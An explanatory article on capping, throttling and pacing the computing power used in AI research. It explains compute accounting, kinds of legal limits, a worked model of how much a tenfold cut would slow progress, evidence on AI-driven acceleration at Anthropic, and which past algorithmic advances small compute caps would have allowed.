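# Limiting computing power to slow AI development: caps, throttles and quotas

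## What computing power does in an AI project, and where it can be limited

Computing power, or compute, is the processing work that chips do for an AI project, or the chip capacity available for it. AI companies need compute to test ideas, train models and run the finished models for customers, so whoever decides how many chips a project gets, or what it may do with them, can speed the project up or slow it down. Managers do this whenever they divide chips among research teams. Governments could do it by law, as several proposals from 2026 recommend.

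Compute is only one input to AI progress, alongside others such as the algorithms and data listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It attracts regulators' attention because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that a government can withhold chips from someone far more easily than it can withhold an idea or a dataset. Large data centers are also hard to hide, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The same paper warns that control over compute can expose private data and entrench whoever holds it.

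### Where the chips go

A training run produces or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers on data. The final run, which produces the model a company releases, is the best-known use of compute but accounts for a fairly small share of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does.

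Experiments affect the speed of AI development because most ideas for improving a model must be tested before anyone knows whether they work, and a small trial is not always conclusive. A University of Chicago team, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. With fewer chips, researchers run fewer trials at once, or smaller ones. Presumably they would drop the least promising trials first, so halving the compute for experiments should reduce progress by less than half.

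Inference means running a finished model. Some inference is internal, as when a company's staff use its models or its AI agents write code and help with research. As the agents improve, buying chips becomes more like hiring staff. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel.

External inference, which serves customers, does little directly for the next model, although the revenue pays for more chips and a company may train on the conversations. Safety research and day-to-day monitoring also need chips. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with wide variation by workload, according to The Rundown AI. Whether extra safety work slows a project depends on where the chips come from. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the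 Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), new capabilities arrive later if the chips are taken from capability research, but not if they are taken from customers.

For a sense of proportion, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company's accounts:

- 64% for research that makes models more capable
- 19% for serving customers
- 2% for customer use that also feeds back into training
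- 4% for programs that screen for misuse
- 4% for other research
- 7% idle

Reported figures show a smaller share of compute going to research. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference.

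These uses compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with investment heading for nearly $700 billion that year. A company would therefore soon find another use for chips that its research team gave up, so a limit on research would cost it less than it first appears.

### Counting compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a chip. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

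A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. To get from FLOP to GPU-hours, one divides by what a chip really achieves in an hour:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × fraction of the peak achieved × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed, it performs a little over 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $187 million. It takes 39 days on 100,000 chips, or 78 days on half as many. Actual runs are of similar size. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which works out to between 86 million and 396 million GPU-hours.

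Companies own or rent a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had about 1.74 million of these at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year before. At the 30% rate, that whole fleet could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days. Nobody would use a whole fleet for one training run, but a run of that size would take up less than 1% of the fleet's yearly capacity.

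Better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The true rate is very uncertain. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and suggests that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

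Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's counts as 3 × 10²⁶. Training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A law that froze only the size of training runs would cut that growth to threefold, which removes about 60% of it on the logarithmic scale usually used to compare compute with capability. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same freeze would cut growth from fiftyfold to tenfold and remove only about 40%.

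This calculation assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate, which they might not, since some of the measured gains appear only in larger runs. Even so, a limit that applies only to the final training run leaves a large source of progress unrestricted.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one training run | The total FLOP in any single run | Experiments, better methods, any number of smaller runs, serving customers |
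| Cap on total research compute | The FLOP or GPU-hours that a company spends on research in a given period | Serving customers; the choice of research within the budget |
| Cap on the research share | The percentage of a company's compute that goes to research | Growth in research compute as the company adds chips |
| Throttle on chips | The rate at which chips work | The number of chips and, unless the throttle can tell workloads apart, what they work on |
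| Limit on chip supply or power | How many chips a company or country can add or run | How the owner divides the chips it has |
| Data center moratorium | New construction in a given place | Existing sites, and construction elsewhere |
| Full pause | All training and research aimed at more capable models | Serving existing models; ideas that people can work out without chips |

A huge training run is hard to disguise, which is an advantage of capping compute per run. But such a cap can miss a model that takes more compute to develop overall. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments. A cap set at the size of GPT-4.5's run would therefore have allowed GPT-5.

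*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors a cap on total research compute, because most algorithmic progress originates there. It adds a ceiling on single training runs as a backstop, so that a company cannot use its whole allowance on one giant model. The total cap is harder to enforce than a limit on single runs, because research consists of many separate jobs and a company could relabel some of them as customer service. A company could also split itself into several firms, each with its own allowance. The essay concedes that a cap on each company constrains only the leaders, so followers catch up.

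A cap on the share of computing power that a company can use for research adjusts to companies of different sizes, but it allows more research computing as a company adds chips. Under a 20% cap, OpenAI would have had about 350,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, nearly as many as it had for all purposes a year earlier.

Limits on chip supply or electricity apply earlier in the supply chain and affect many more people. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Critics consider data center moratoriums blunt because they restrict ordinary customers and scientific systems, such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold, as much as frontier research.

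A full pause would not stop all AI progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests a simple version in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. It expects that people would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and that companies might stockpile training data before the pause.

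Waiting periods and taxes often appear alongside these limits. A waiting period restricts which models may help with research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier, but does not cap compute. A tax makes research compute more expensive and lets companies decide how much to use. The case for a tax is strongest where harm grows smoothly with the amount of compute. A fixed maximum gives more certainty where crossing a threshold could be catastrophic.

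### Thresholds are not caps

Most of the FLOP figures in law so far are thresholds above which a developer takes on duties, and they don't limit how much computing power it can use. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a lower threshold, which *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, an online research summary, gives as 10²⁵ FLOP. The duties include reporting, testing a model's capabilities and keeping track of incidents. Under either set of rules, a company could train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it accepted the duties, whereas a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would prohibit that training run.

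The distinction affects how precise the number needs to be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and a filter can tolerate some mistakes. It will miss some capable models. AlphaFold 2 surpassed human experts at predicting protein shapes with fewer than 10²³ operations, far below either threshold. Falling costs also bring old capabilities within reach of smaller budgets. According to Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The filter will also catch more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Under a threshold, that growth means more paperwork. A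 fixed ceiling at the same figure would grow steadily more restrictive, because more companies could afford to exceed it.

Estimates of training compute usually cover only the main phase of the final training run. The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and for later fine-tuning, so a model can be under a compute threshold by one method and over it by the other.

### From the pause letter to pacing

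In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known early call to limit training. It asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The limit was defined relative to GPT-4 rather than as a number of FLOP.

The usual objection to a six-month pause on large training runs is that chips and research methods keep improving during it. This creates an overhang, an unused capacity to advance that companies can draw on as soon as the pause ends. Later models then arrive less than six months late, and nobody gains time when it would help most, which is when dangerous capabilities are close enough to study. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes this argument at length but allows two exceptions. A shortage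 of chips would keep the overhang small, and a complete stop could still be right if harm came suddenly and without warning signs.

By 2026 the discussion had moved to pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability without necessarily stopping development. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Soon after the proposal, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Attention also shifted from training runs to the research behind them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if only training runs are delayed, better methods accumulate unused and rivals may steal them. The think tank IFP would use pacing only once automated AI research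 crosses a defined level of risk, and would then push companies to move resources to serving customers or to safety.

These are quite different policies under one name. Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder but expects some form of pacing anyway, and complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Without a clear meaning, opponents can attack plans that nobody has made and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

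## How much a tenfold cut would slow a project: a worked model

Cutting an AI project's research compute to a tenth would probably slow its progress by less than a factor of ten. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong estimates that progress would be about 6 times slower, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI development, modified to handle a sudden loss of chips.

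The model compares two projects that stop adding chips and staff on the same day, one with all its research compute and the other with a tenth. Most companies plan to keep adding chips, so the slowdown relative to their actual plans would be larger. In the model, the second project cuts every use of research compute to a tenth, but a real company would presumably protect the uses it valued most and slow down a little less.

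### The two equations

Let E be the effective compute behind the project's best model, which stands for its capability, and let S be software efficiency, the gain from better methods. Forecasters often call the growth of S software progress instead of algorithmic progress. If the project spends T FLOP a year on training, then

increase in E per year = T × S

growth rate of S = R × S^(−b)

R is research effort, the combined contribution of experiments, staff and AI agents. b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If b is 1, a project whose methods are twice as good needs twice the effort for its next 1% improvement.

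Dividing the first equation by E gives the speed of progress, v:

v = T × S ÷ E

On the day of the cut, T falls by a factor of k. The project keeps its methods and its best model, so S and E don't change, and v also falls by a factor of k. A tenfold cut therefore slows the project tenfold at first.

The project then regains some of its speed. The researchers still have a tenth of their chips, so S keeps growing, while E now grows slowly. With T constant, v rises whenever the growth rate of S exceeds v. But v can't fully recover, because a project that runs fewer experiments also improves its methods more slowly. If research effort scales as compute^e and e is 0.6, a tenfold cut in compute reduces effort about fourfold.

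Comparing the two projects when each reaches the same E gives the lasting slowdown, N. The cut project has k times less training compute but is only N times slower. Since v = T × S ÷ E, its methods must be k/N times better than the other project's were at that level of capability. It found these better methods during the extra time it took to reach that level.

Once the recovery is over, v stays in a fixed proportion to the growth rate of S, so software progress is also N times slower. Part of that comes from the loss of effort, which is k^e. The rest comes from the cut project having used up more of the easy ideas, which makes the next improvement harder by (k/N)^b. So

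N = k^e × (k/N)^b

and solving for N gives

**N = k^((e + b)/(1 + b))**

With the illustrative values e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.78, and a tenfold cut in compute makes progress 6 times slower. At the same capability, the project with less compute has methods about 1.7 times better than its rival's. Halving compute makes progress 1.7 times slower, and a hundredfold cut makes it 36 times slower.

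The formula still holds as AI agents improve. Better agents raise research effort as E grows, but the comparison is between projects at the same E, so their agents are equally able. The project with less computing power runs fewer of them.

If b is very large, methods barely improve however much effort goes into them, so nothing makes up for the lost training compute and the slowdown is the full factor of ten. If b is 0, using up the easy ideas doesn't make further progress harder, so the slowdown depends only on the loss of research effort and is k^e, or about 4.

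The recovery takes time, so the cut slows small advances more than large ones. The table gives solutions to the two equations for a project whose training compute was growing fivefold a year and whose methods were improving threefold a year until both projects stopped adding chips. It leaves out help from AI agents as they improve, which would shorten all the times.

| Growth in effective compute | Time with all chips | Time with a tenth | Slowdown |
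|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 2.7 years | 8.5 |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 11.6 years | 7.0 |
| 100 times | 6.5 years | 41 years | 6.3 |

A regulator who wanted a short delay would therefore get more from a sudden cut than the sixfold figure suggests.

### Why older models misstate a sudden cut

Earlier models define effective compute as C × S, where C is all the training compute used so far. They include Epoch AI's GATE model, the standard AI Futures Model, and a model that grew out of Tom Davidson's report on the speed of AI takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Multiplying the totals does little harm while both grow smoothly. But a cut reduces the compute used per year, and these models include only the running total.

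A company that loses chips keeps its trained models and can go on improving them. Dividing C by ten would therefore overstate the damage, because capability would immediately drop tenfold, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain it on the smaller budget.

Alternatively, the modeler could keep C at its current total and let it grow from there at a tenth of the old rate. S would still multiply the whole total, including FLOP that the company spent years before the new methods existed. If software accounts for most of the growth in capability, the cut then appears to slow progress by only about half or less. This understates the slowdown, because the company has to spend compute on a new method before any model benefits from it.

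The revised model avoids both errors by applying S only to new training. To do this, it treats all training as a single run that never ends. Real companies sometimes start from scratch, for instance when they adopt a new architecture. That would be very slow on a tenth of the chips, so if anything this simplification makes the model underestimate the slowdown.

### How firm the sixfold figure is

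For a tenfold cut, the formula gives these slowdowns:

| | b = 0 | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.4** | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| **e = 0.6** | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| **e = 0.8** | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The value of e comes from polling AI researchers. Based on their answers, the AI Futures Project assumed that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, which puts e near 0.4 today. In the simulation, compute matters more later, when AI agents supply plenty of labor and chips for experiments become the scarce input. Few researchers can have experienced the situation they were asked about. Their answers also concern small changes, and nobody knows whether the same e holds across a tenfold cut.

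Nobody can observe b directly either, but past growth allows a rough estimate. If research effort and software have both been growing steadily, then S^b must have grown as fast as effort did. The AI Futures Project puts the growth of experiment compute at about threefold a year. With e at 0.6 and a small contribution from new staff, research effort would have grown about 2.2-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, b is about 0.7 and a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5.9. If they improved tenfold a year, b is about 0.35 and the cut slows progress by a factor of 5. Fast progress in the past suggests that ideas have not been getting much harder to find, so a project with few chips can make up more of the loss through better methods.

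The current rate of software progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the simulation. Growth in training compute is better known, though analysts estimate it from spending and hardware because companies publish little.

The date of the cut makes less difference. With the other inputs at their median values, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI is at the time of the cut. For a cut two years before AI can take over a project's coding, the median slowdown is about 5.

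When a limit starts matters far more if it only stops compute from growing than if it removes chips the project already has. In one run of the AI Futures Model, full automation of coding arrives in 2030 by default. Freezing experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 moves it to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 delays it by only about a year, because the project has already received most of the chips it would have used.

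### Greenblatt's rule

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a simpler relationship. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, states it as

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labor may come from people or AI. If labor stays the same, a tenfold cut in research compute slows software progress by 10^0.45, or 2.8 times.

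That slowdown is much smaller than sixfold, but Greenblatt's rule covers only the search for better methods. The cut also takes away nine-tenths of the compute for training models with those methods. Replacing e with 0.45 in the slowdown formula, and keeping b at 0.8, gives an overall slowdown of about fivefold, which is much closer to the sixfold estimate.

The rule also holds labor constant, which gets less realistic as AI agents do more of the work, because they run on the same chips. If agents supplied all the labor and it shrank in proportion to the compute, the exponents would add up to 1 and software progress would slow by the full factor of ten.

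Labor in this rule is a stricter measure than the number of workers or lines of code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI help worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours, without AI, for each hour that passes. That includes meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped that much. With compute unchanged, a fourfold acceleration would make software progress 2.1 times faster.

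Because the rule multiplies labor by compute, enough labor can always make up for missing chips. Making researchers 6.6 times more productive would cancel out a tenfold cut's effect on software progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the opposite view, that past some point more labor might achieve nothing without chips to test the ideas. It treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. The AI Futures Model is closer to that objection, because in it adding coders can raise a project's research effort at most 15-fold. If that is right, a limit on compute becomes more effective as AI labor gets cheaper, whereas under Greenblatt's rule better AI can keep making up for the limit.

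### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from chips

A study of Anthropic provides some evidence on how much labor and compute each contribute. The AI evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

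The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

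METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it presents as a guess. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Training compute grew no faster than before, so methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. With Greenblatt's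 exponents, it would be about 3.5 to 7 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labor, and Cotra settles on roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

In Cotra's calculation, AI labor alone speeds up the search for better methods. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labor to compute. If AI makes labor K times more productive and the price of chips is constant, adding chips is worth the money until compute has also grown K-fold. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

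Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the additional research compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute does not include experiments. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR did not rule out growth in research compute as a whole. One Anthropic researcher interviewed by METR described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

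The 36% is derived from the rule and the company's incentives, not from a count of Anthropic's chips. The weakest assumption is that chips have a constant price, which Tadepalli accepts is probably false. Chips were scarce, so using more for research meant leaving fewer for customers or training, or buying more at a high price. If the cost of an extra chip rises steeply, a company adds fewer chips and AI accounts for more of the combined gain. But the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%. Slow planning could have the same effect, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the worthwhile increase after a full year.

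A much larger weight on labor would also restore METR's figure. Tadepalli considers this implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and under this kind of rule a company that spends its money well divides it in proportion to the exponents. That evidence is incomplete for Anthropic, because Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai separates out staff costs only for the two Chinese companies.

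Some of the disagreement is over how to count the effect of extra chips. METR may have credited AI with the effect of chips that were worth buying only because AI had made the researchers more productive. A government considering a limit would care more about what happens without those chips. Suppose AI makes researchers four times more productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, software progress becomes four times faster if research compute can grow to match, but only 2.1 times faster if a limit holds research compute fixed. Tadepalli therefore sees the argument as a reason to favor limits on research compute. The argument would be much weaker if Anthropic's research compute had hardly grown, but the company's chip records are not public.

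### Slower growth instead of a cut

Many limits would let compute keep growing, only more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower growth would affect time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

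Their equation for better methods has the same form as the one above, except that experiment compute is the only input. Methods and training compute together determine the time horizon. If both the horizon and compute have grown at constant rates, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute, say from threefold a year to 1.7-fold, would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

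Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are trained with nearly the same methods and differ mainly in training compute. Ten times as much compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times longer. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The largest models fell slightly below the line. Whitfill and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the theory but not decisive, because they studied only two families and derived most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

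The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that can do so 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. The delays grow if the returns to training compute are also diminishing, and there are hints of this in the largest models. A model that can complete week-long tasks half the time would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

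The time horizons are the best-measured input. OpenAI's past compute is partly reconstructed from spending figures, which involves guessing which chips the company used and how busy they were. Leaving out labor makes little difference. In a version that gives labor about twice the weight of experiment compute, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, that version includes only human researchers, and their number grows steadily at 1.6-fold a year.

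Compute growth may slow even without a law. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing a model. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, while building a data center takes one to two years and building a chip factory takes four to five. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. A legal limit on growth would have little effect if companies could barely exceed it anyway.

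The proportional rule assumes that AI labor cannot speed up research unless compute also grows faster. METR's findings at Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption, since progress roughly doubled and faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips for experiments, much of the speed-up still came from compute, and the rule may be a fair approximation. The forecast's delays are probably too long if AI labor caused most of the speed-up.

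## Which past advances a compute cap would have blocked

About half of the methods behind two leading open AI models came from research that would have fitted under a very strict compute cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) bases that figure on how much compute the original researchers used. This suggests that caps would do little to stop people from discovering better methods. But a second study found that the most valuable methods help mainly in large training runs, so a cap could still prevent developers from benefiting much from them.

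### What the original experiments needed

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, listed 36 methods used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. Both companies had described their training in detail. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The methods range from ways of splitting text into pieces to ways of spreading a model over thousands of chips.

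For each entry, Barnett added up the FLOP used for every model the researchers trained for the paper that introduced the method. The total for the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware. The Transformer team used one machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

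These measurements correspond to two kinds of cap. An operations cap limits the total FLOP someone may use in a given period, while a hardware cap limits the combined speed of their chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are ways to do the same calculation more efficiently. Researchers can check them with a short test, but that test may need many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, used negligible FLOP but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

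The table counts the catalog entries that fit under each cap. Only 23 of the entries have hardware figures.

| Cap | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| 100 H100s | 20 of 23 (87%) |

Barnett's strictest examples are a cap of eight H100s and a cap at the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, around 100,000 times less than the largest runs today. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone "are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

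The two caps, 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s, block different innovations. Eight of the ten innovations that needed more than eight H100s are methods for training across many chips or fitting larger models onto them. A lab that could never own more than eight chips would have little use for most of these. Both caps together would have allowed 10 of the 23 innovations with hardware figures.

A hardware cap also lets researchers do large experiments slowly. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak speed perform about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a month. The experiments behind Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to balance a model's size against its training data, used about 10²³ FLOP. They would take around 17 months on those chips, or almost nine years under an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP a month. The effect of an operations cap therefore depends heavily on how often the allowance renews.

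### Newer methods used more compute

The halfway figure combines early innovations that used little compute with recent ones that used much more. Excluding innovations with negligible FLOP, the compute behind each new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware use grew about 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the increase.

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 12 of the 15 innovations from before 2022 but only 6 of the 21 since then. All six are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics as earlier methods, so they don't change what a model learns. The cap would have blocked all eight innovations from 2024.

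If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation with substantial experiments will use 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

This doesn't prove that newer ideas require more compute, because researchers who have more chips tend to use them. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so Barnett's figures are not minimum requirements.

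### Failed experiments and tests at full size

The catalog lists successes, and the papers that introduced them seldom report every failed attempt. The unreported experiments could have used a lot of compute, since most research compute at the three companies Denain and Wu studied went to work other than final training runs. But including failures might not change the count much. If each innovation took ten times the published compute, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 14 of the 36 instead of 18. If each took a hundred times as much, the cap would have allowed 11. Both counts assume that the nine innovations with negligible FLOP would still fit.

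A more serious problem is that a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company that couldn't run large tests might waste its one big training run on such an idea.

Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Multi-query attention is a technique that saves memory, but in 2019 researchers tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. According to Epoch AI, its value became clear only as models grew. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, helped small networks in 2016 and still helps large ones.

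Barnett's catalog includes only some of the later tests that establish whether a method works at scale. For example, it includes DeepSeek's test of a technique for teaching models to fill gaps in text, which used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10²² in the original study. The catalog also omits methods that companies keep secret, and it omits the later phases of training, which have produced many recent gains, including models that reason at length before answering.

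### Gains that grow with scale

Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much compute each method saves. The team wanted to explain an earlier finding that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers took a small Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. For example, a newer method of encoding each word's position in a sentence reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold gain, but together the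 changes produced only a 1.33-fold gain.

The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. For both designs, the error that training can remove shrinks as compute C grows:

removable error = constant × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster with scale. To find its advantage, one asks how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. Setting the two errors equal gives

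Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the efficiency advantage of early Transformers over LSTMs about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, it reaches 352-fold.

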